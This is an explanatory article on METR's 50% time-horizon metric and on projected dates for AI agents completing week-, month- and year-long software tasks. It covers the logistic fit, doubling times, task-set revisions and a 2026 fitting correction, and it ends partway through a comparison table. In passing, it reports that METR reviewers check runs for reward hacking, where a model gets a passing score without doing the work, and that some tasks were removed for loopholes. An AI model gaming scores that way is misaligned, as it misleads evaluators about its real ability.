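# Projected dates for AI agents completing week-long, month-long and year-long tasks

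## What a task horizon is and how a trend becomes a date

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line and a code editor, to work through a job step by step on its own. In 2019 the best language models could handle software tasks that take a person about two seconds. By November 2026 they could handle tasks that take about a working week. The growth between those points looks fairly regular on a chart, so several researchers have extended the line to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person a week, a month or a year.

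These forecasts use a measure developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% task horizon, which METR calls a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The hours measure how hard the task is, not how long an agent can run before it goes wrong. According to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

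### Measuring a horizon

The measurement starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. METR's enlarged set of January 2026, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. The steps of a long task have to depend on one another, as they do in debugging a complex system where each fix exposes the next fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

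METR then pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If a task has no usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the TH1.1 tasks rely on such estimates.

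These professionals come to each task cold, which matters a lot for what "a month of work" means. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. So the month in these projections is a month for a capable newcomer. (One would expect the ratio to shrink on longer jobs, since a newcomer learns the code only once, but the experiment was small and does not settle it.)

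Next, the agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, usually on the verdict of an automatic scoring program, which gives a success rate for every task. Success rates fall as human time rises, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the fall, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

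Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The fit finds two numbers for each agent. One is $h$, the 50% horizon: when $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is exactly one half. The other is $\beta$, the slope, which governs how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ yields the formula that METR gives for the horizon at any success rate:

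$$\text{horizon at } p = h \times \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is $h$. At $p = 0.8$ the bracket equals one quarter, so an agent with $\beta = 1$ has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A smaller $\beta$ flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

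The number is also imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide partly because there were too few long tasks. No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

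### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots one horizon per agent against the release date of the agent's model, using a logarithmic vertical scale, and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons. METR therefore found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it into its statistical model.

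The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line up but barely changes its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's stronger professionals may also have taken on the harder tasks, a bias that would affect the slope and that the analysis could not rule out.

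### From a doubling time to a date

Forecasting a date from the trend requires a target task length. Most projections use 40 hours for a working week, 167 for a working month and about 2,000 for a working year. A 30-day calendar month has 720 hours, but people work only some of them, so Kwa and colleagues chose 167 (one twelfth of 2,000) to keep the comparison with human workers fair. A 720-hour target would require 2.1 more doublings, which at seven months each would push the forecast back by 15 months.

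The wait is then

$$\text{months to wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

where the logarithm counts how many doublings separate the present horizon from the target. Take a horizon of one hour in early 2025, roughly where the best models stood. Since $\log_2 167$ is 7.4, a working month was 7.4 doublings away. At seven months each that makes 52 months, and the crossing date, when the line reaches the target, falls in mid-2029. This back-of-the-envelope answer sits inside the window of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that METR itself published.

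The same calculation works for the other thresholds and for a shorter doubling time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months in its account of METR's November 2026 update.

| Target | Working hours | Doublings from 1 hour | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 40 | 5.3 | 37 months | 19 months |
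| Month | 167 | 7.4 | 52 months | 27 months |
| Year | 2,000 | 11.0 | 77 months | 39 months |

A year is twelve times as long as a month, which is only 3.6 doublings. A forecaster who expects month-long tasks in 2029 and a steady seven-month doubling time will therefore expect year-long tasks by about 2031. For the same reason, an error in the starting point has a limited effect on the date. If the present horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the crossing date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the seven-month pace. Halving the doubling time, however, halves the entire wait.

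There is some evidence that doublings in task length are not equally hard for AI, although the projections treat them as much alike. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found the curve nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight upward line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The leading models are now well past the flat stretch, which is mildly reassuring for projections that start from several hours. But the tasks stop at 30 hours, so they can't show whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way out to 167 or 2,000 hours.

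For year-long tasks, even the meaning of the target becomes unclear. In its January note, METR asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do it with no feedback at all. None of the tasks in the set at that time involved interacting with a human, so the measurements could not support one reading over the other.

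Every projection makes four choices:

- Starting point: which horizon counts as the present one, and on what date.
- Growth rate: how long a doubling takes, which depends on the years of data in the fit.
- Shape of the curve: whether doublings keep a constant length, stretch out, or get shorter each time (a superexponential trend).
- Success rate: whether the target is 50%, 80% or something stricter.

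METR uses an exponential curve by default. It compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This is stronger evidence that the trend was exponential over those six years than that it will remain so for the next six.

### What the success rate does to a date

A headline like "month-long tasks by 2029" almost always refers to the 50% horizon. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so it also matters how much later the date would be under a stricter standard.

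GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, which relayed the figure from METR's report. The ratio is about 5.5, or 2.5 doublings, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.8 in METR's formula. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 17 months after the 50% horizon does, and if they double every 3.6 months, it does so nine months after. At the slower pace, extrapolating from GPT-5 puts the 50% horizon at a working month in March 2029 and the 80% horizon there in August 2030.

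That calculation holds only if the two horizons grow at the same speed. They did in the original data, where Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%, and the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter throughout. The ratio has been different for some later models. On METR's figures from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a gap of well over three doublings.

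Some of that gap may come from the fitted curve rather than the model. The logistic formula implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted slope, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had only improved, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. For recent models in general, METR reports that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At seven months per doubling, the largest of these changes would delay a 50% date by about four months and bring an 80% date forward by seven. The gap between the two dates is therefore less certain than the 17-month figure for GPT-5 implies,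 and METR's curve probably exaggerates it.

The method is unreliable for success rates above 80%. *Where's my ten minute AGI* naively extrapolates that a model with a 50% horizon of about one hour has a 99% horizon of less than a minute, and the same calculation gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. Neither figure deserves much weight. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

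## METR's first projection, March 2025

METR published its first dates for month-long tasks in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR later added "Software" to the title). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a line to six years of models and extended it, which gave a 50% horizon of one working month around the end of the decade. Most later projections start from METR's measurements, so they inherit many of this paper's choices.

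### The data behind the line

HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplied 97 of the paper's 170 tasks. These 97 take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the remaining 66 for this study and called them SWAA. They are single steps of software work that take 30 seconds at most, such as guessing which of four files contains a password.

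METR needed SWAA's easier tasks to measure the oldest models. Models before GPT-4 scored close to zero on HCAST, so HCAST alone could not have extended the chart back to GPT-2 in 2019. Without that longer history, the forecast would have been too uncertain to be useful. METR staff have described an early chart that used only HCAST and a few models released within six months of each other. When they extended it by just 12 months, the 95% interval for the horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years.

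The long baseline that makes the projection possible depends on the very short SWAA tasks. METR wrote these without running any model on them and dropped five that more than one person had failed. There are still few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes to connect SWAA with the longer tasks. GPT-2 also could not work with METR's agent software, so METR gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks. Without SWAA, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the full period, which suggests that SWAA did not distort the slope much.

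To time the tasks, METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, and only the successes count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues think this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed more time often gave up. If so, the paper understates how fast AI was improving.

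METR tested 13 models and fitted the trend to the 11 that were at the frontier when they were released. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about 50 minutes. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, models of that generation succeeded almost always on tasks under four minutes but less than 10% of the time on tasks over four hours.

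### From 50 minutes to a month

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the target for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for each task would also surpass humans at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that can complete month-long tasks might be able to learn a company's context as they do, and then do work that METR's self-contained tasks leave out. The forecast covers only software and research tasks, not everything in Ngo's definition.

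In the first version of the paper, the doubling time was 212 days. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and a working month of 167 hours is almost exactly eight doublings above that. Eight doublings at 212 days each take a little under five years, so extrapolating from o1 gives a horizon of one working month in the second half of 2029.

The window around that date differs between versions of the paper. It ran from late 2028 to early 2031 in the first version and an intermediate one, but runs from mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the third. The fitted doubling time also fell from 212 days to 207. Over eight doublings, that makes the projected date 40 days earlier, which helps explain the window's earlier start but not its later end. The most likely explanation is that METR's margin of error widened when it refitted the line, not that METR changed its mind about AI progress.

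The late end of the projection seems less certain than the early end. A condensed version of the paper gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. That interval ends a year earlier than the full paper's, but the two start within a few months of each other.

METR wrote that AI agents would be able to complete week-long tasks if the same trend continued for two to four more years, to somewhere between March 2027 and March 2029. METR's first horizons of about a working week came in November 2026, a few months before that range began.

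METR also argued that its projected dates would move by only about two years even if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. This helps explain why METR was willing to publish dates based on a set of tasks it knew to be imperfect.

### A faster line through 2024 and 2025

Growth appeared to have sped up in 2024, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a second trend line to the models of 2024 and 2025 alone. It put the date for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier, in 2027. For agents to go from 50-minute tasks to 167-hour tasks by the spring of 2027, the length of task they can complete would have to double roughly every three and a half months, twice the pace of the long-term trend.

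Either line was reasonable. METR thought that recent progress might predict the future better than progress before 2024, but it had low confidence in the line for the shorter period because only seven frontier models fell in it. METR left it to later work to test whether the change in slope was statistically significant. The line for the shorter period turned out to be the better one, at least over the next 20 months. The doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update is almost exactly what that line required.

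The paper also reports an even steeper trend, which turned out to be less trustworthy. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public software projects, with estimates of how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. Kwa and colleagues took the published results of six models and fitted time horizons in the usual way. The horizons again grew exponentially, doubling in under three months.

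| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The two sets are roughly similar for o1 but differ by a factor of seven or eight for the oldest models. This seems to be because the annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's contractors start without knowing it. Getting to know the code takes up most of the time on a small fix but little of it on a big one, so the annotators' figures are far too low for easy issues and about right for hard ones.

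METR checked this by paying contractors to do six of the issues. Four came from the group labelled "under 15 minutes", each of which was assigned a length of 3.9 minutes in the analysis. They took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. The two from the one-to-four-hour group averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

So the easy issues took about eight times as long as the analysis assumed. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench horizon by eight gives about seven minutes, close to its 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. This correction is crude and based on only four issues, but it suggests that much of the faster growth on SWE-bench came from the time estimates. Later results also support this. If horizons had kept doubling in under three months starting from o1, they would have reached a month by November 2026, when METR's best figures were about a quarter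 of that.

### How much could errors in the data move the date?

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the projected date for month-long tasks depended on noise and on their own choices. For each source of error, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and recorded the date when it reached 167 hours.

| Source of error | What the authors varied |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Redrew the set of tasks at random, so that some counted twice and others not at all |
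| Luck in the agents' attempts | Redrew the attempts in the same way |
| Choice of models | Redrew the models in the same way |
| Settings of the analysis | Tried ten combinations, with and without a lower weight for groups of similar tasks, and with weaker or stronger regularisation (a setting that restrains the fitted curves) |
| Human times | Multiplied each task's length by a random factor, taken from the real spread of people's times |
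| Years of data | Used only the 2024–2025 models |

With the full six years of data, the middle 80% of the resulting dates spanned only about two years, because hardly any version of the data produced growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. Fitting only the 2024–2025 models moved the date by 2.5 years, so the choice of years mattered more than the combined noise in the tasks, attempts and human times.

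In the row for human times, random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out because some times are too long and others too short. An error shared by all the tasks, the kind ErnestScribbler examined later, does not cancel out, and this test cannot reveal it.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tested one likely source of shared error. METR had no usable human completion times for 21 of the 170 tasks, so it estimated their lengths. When the contributor removed these tasks, the projection still reached month-long tasks before 2030 on the overall trend, or in 2028 on the trend for models since GPT-4o. The contributor tentatively suggested that METR's estimates were good, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI ever solved them, in which case errors in their lengths would hardly affect the fitted curves.

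Some choices outside the 10,000 draws had larger effects on individual models. RE-Bench and many HCAST tasks produce continuous scores, which METR converts to pass or fail. Using the raw scores instead raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about 50 minutes to nearly two hours, a little over one doubling. METR preferred pass/fail scoring because averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than matching human performance half the time. In a later review of its modelling, METR reported that fixing a mistake in the regularisation cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about two months of progress at the seven-month doubling pace (METR, 2026).

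These tests all measure how well METR knows the trend up to March 2025, but METR said most of its uncertainty was about whether the trend would continue and whether it applied to real work.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program scores the result, so the goal has to be precise. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, its environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. A month of real work would usually break several of these conditions. METR raised a further problem in its January 2026 note. AI companies can train models directly on any task that a program can score, so such tasks are likely to overstate what AI can do.

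If messy work shortens agents' horizons by a constant factor, the projected date for month-long tasks slips by a fixed number of months. If it also slows the growth of those horizons, the delay gets longer with every doubling, and the projection for year-long tasks could be badly wrong even if the one for week-long tasks was about right.

Kwa and colleagues tried to separate these two cases. Two contractors and a researcher scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether an opponent exploits weak play, and whether part of the scoring is hidden. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This favours a fixed delay, but the evidence is limited because even the messier tasks fit in METR's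 test environment, and none is close to a month long.

"Messy" is also hard to define. In one experiment METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. The change more than doubled the time people needed, from 24 minutes to 53, yet o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt included the phrase "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document used "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase it searched more widely. Because METR measures a task's length by the time people need, o1 appeared to do better on a task twice as long, for a reason that has little to do with its general ability.

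The paper came closest to everyday work in an experiment with METR's own code. METR had three models attempt five recent issues from an internal project, and the project's maintainers judged the results as they would a colleague's. The issues that maintainers finished fastest were not reliably easy for the models. One of these required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, but the models almost never succeeded. The models knew the tools better than the contractors did, but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

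METR's projected date is for tasks that would take a newcomer a month. AI agents would reach tasks that take an insider a month later than that. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which implies a delay of 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling. The delay is probably shorter, since the gap between contractors and maintainers should narrow on long jobs.

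In a forum comment, Kwa guessed that horizons on most other software tasks are within a factor of about ten of METR's. A tenfold difference would shift the projected dates by about two years, as in METR's argument about measurement error. Kwa did not extend the guess to office work in general.

### Why METR published no accelerating forecast

METR thought the trend might change. Training models specifically to act as agents could speed it up, as could using AI to automate AI research. Slower growth in computing power could slow it down, although better algorithms might make up for some of that. METR did not estimate the size of any of these effects.

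METR also noted a reason why the curve might eventually bend upwards. An AI that can do everything a person can, however long it takes, has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. When METR announced the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project pressed this point and proposed a superexponential trend in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last.

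Kwa replied that he basically agreed, but that such a forecast was too speculative for an academic paper. The data could not determine how fast the doubling times were shrinking, so the answer would depend mainly on whether the forecaster assumed 10% or 20%. The paper gives a related statistical reason. It had only 11 frontier models, and a straight line already explained at least 96% of the variation in the (logarithmic) horizons, so a curve with more parameters was more likely to fit the noise. Even with METR's later measurements, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

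Kwa's other reason was that a superexponential forecast would have added little. The two straight lines already gave dates of 2027 and 2029–2030 for month-long tasks, and he thought these dates roughly covered the authors' uncertainty.

For a working month the claim stands up to a quick check. Take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in late February 2025 and a first doubling of seven months:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Working month | Working year |
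|---|---|---|
| Same length | August 2029 | September 2031 |
| 10% shorter | May 2028 | March 2029 |
| 20% shorter | July 2027 | October 2027 |

For month-long tasks, both dates from the accelerating projections fall between those from METR's two lines, but this isn't true for year-long tasks. At a constant doubling time of three and a half months, the faster line would reach 2,000 hours in about June 2028. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, it would get there eight months sooner. The doublings would by then be so short that going from a month to a year would take only three months, compared with two years on the slower straight line.

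## METR's later measurements and the first week-long horizons

METR kept measuring new models after March 2025, and each of the record-setting models below was above the trend line for a seven-month doubling time. In about 18 months, the longest measured 50% horizon grew from roughly an hour to roughly a working week.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
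| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h | TH1.1, corrected fit |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 h | – | TH2 |

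METR published the figures in the first four rows in January 2026, after re-measuring older models on TH1.1. The original figures, on TH1, were mostly shorter. tdo relayed 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Between the two, xAI's Grok 4 held the record at 1 hour 50 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, Faisal reports only "about a work week", usually taken as 40 hours. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's account of early access to the model, dates the model's launch to 3 September.

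The intervals of neighbouring models overlap a lot, so the size of the increase from one model to the next is uncertain. The growth across several models is fairly certain, since the upper end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval is an hour below the lower end of Opus 4.5's.

The chart also lags behind model releases. METR tunes the agent software on a small practice set, then runs each model six times per task, for about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the work. METR says the process takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. After the May 2026 update, the chart still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so a model may have reached a given horizon before the chart showed it.

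### TH1.1 and a shorter doubling time

By the end of 2025, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours.

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. All the added tasks came from HCAST. They were not in the first paper but had since passed METR's quality checks. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. METR gave 26 of the 53 revised tasks a new human completion time.

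TH1.1 had more long tasks for testing strong models, with 31 estimated to take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1, and the rest were estimates. Timing even one attempt at such a task takes at least a day of a professional's work, and many attempts fail. The extra tasks still narrowed the intervals. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

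The change of tasks also changed the trend:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row shows no change partly because METR reused its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth. The line got steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which can easily happen without a strict rule for choosing tasks.

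This effect is larger than the one ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times, so replacing some of the tasks evidently matters more than uncertainty about how long they take humans.

A forecaster in January 2026 could also move the projected date for month-long tasks by a year just by choosing a different one of METR's own fits. A working month is about five doublings from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. With a doubling time of 165 days, AI agents would reach it in February 2028. With 131 days they would reach it in September 2027, and with the 89 days fitted to models since 2024, in February 2027.

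METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its in-house Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch explains little of the change in the trend, but it did affect the measurements of individual models. On the same TH1 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270.

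### The correction of March 2026

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March it found a mistake in its curve-fitting and cut the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR finds each model's horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ by looking for the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. Its code had been maximising a slightly different quantity:

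$$C \cdot \ell(h, \beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

Here $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve matches the results. The second term penalizes steep slopes, which makes every curve flatter than the data support. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, and its many successes on them fix the left side of the curve. A curve that falls too gently from there crosses 50% too far to the right. For a weak model, the failures on longer tasks fix the right side, so the crossing point moves left.

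The mistake therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. METR fixed it by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the first table predate the fix, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The correction changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a quarter of a doubling, or one month at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the same pace. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in TH1.1, so it depends on the shape of the curve where METR had no data.

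About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, which is fully public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

METR thinks the successes were real, though they look suspicious. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at optimisation problems generally. The result more likely shows that a handful of tasks can move a model's horizon by several hours when it is near the top of the range.

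There is also a good case for giving all models' curves the same slope instead of fitting one for each. When METR tried this, it gave the best predictions of results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian later found the same on all but one of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. METR's figures imply that the shared slope puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, even before any allowance for errors in the human times, so eight hours would have been just as defensible as METR's official figure of about 12.

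The gap between 8 and 12 hours is small for a forecast, about half a doubling. TH1.1's inability to measure much longer horizons was a bigger problem. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the TH1.1 chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that Mythos's measured horizon was near or above 16 hours. METR added no further points to the chart.

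### The update of 20 November 2026

METR published its next measurements in November, with a new task set, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the measurements as evidence about abilities that could speed up AI research and development. They add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

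TH2 includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. These tasks let METR measure the best models again. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had 50% horizons of about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

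That is roughly 110 days, between the 131 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. The pace on the new tasks was therefore not unusual, and TH2 gave no sign that progress had stalled once the tasks became longer.

The human times are a weakness of TH2 because most of them are estimates, as Faisal reports. The same was already true of the long tasks in TH1.1. If the estimates are too high for long tasks in particular, this would affect the doubling time as well as the horizons, because the newest models' horizons depend heavily on those estimates. Older models' horizons barely depend on them, since these models fail nearly all the long tasks whatever length METR assigns.

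If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours, the average doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Astra would be 4.0 months instead of 3.3. Growth would still be much faster than one doubling every seven months.

### Tasks that need judgment

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. If AI is improving mainly on work that programs can check, it could have a week-long horizon on METR's tasks and a much shorter one on other work.

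The November update therefore included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them good enough to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models made some progress on the design task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The design was still of no use to METR, most likely because the bar is lower than the standard METR applies to its own research, though the design may also have only barely reached the bar.

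These results can't be used to project a date. Two grades a year apart show that models improved, but they aren't enough to fit a doubling time or to tell how many more grades separate Opus 5.5 from a competent researcher. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are especially hard to quantify. In the same article, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

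The results limit what can be concluded from the week-long horizon. METR has not measured horizons on judgment-heavy work, so the results do not show that those horizons are growing more slowly. But a month-long project usually involves more decisions about what is worth doing than a week-long one. A month-long horizon on checkable tasks might therefore be weaker evidence about ordinary month-long jobs than a week-long horizon is about ordinary week-long jobs.

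### How the March 2025 lines fared

METR's first projection for week-long tasks can now be checked against later measurements. The table below extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 50-minute time horizon at three doubling times and compares the results with those measurements. Seven months was METR's long-term doubling time, three and a half months roughly matches its faster projection, and four months is the figure that news reports usually quote for the original chart. The predictions are calculated from these doubling times and were not published by METR.

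| Model | 7-month line | 4-month line | 3.5-month line | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4 h | 2.1 h | 2.5 h | 2.3 h (TH1), 3.6 h (TH1.1) |
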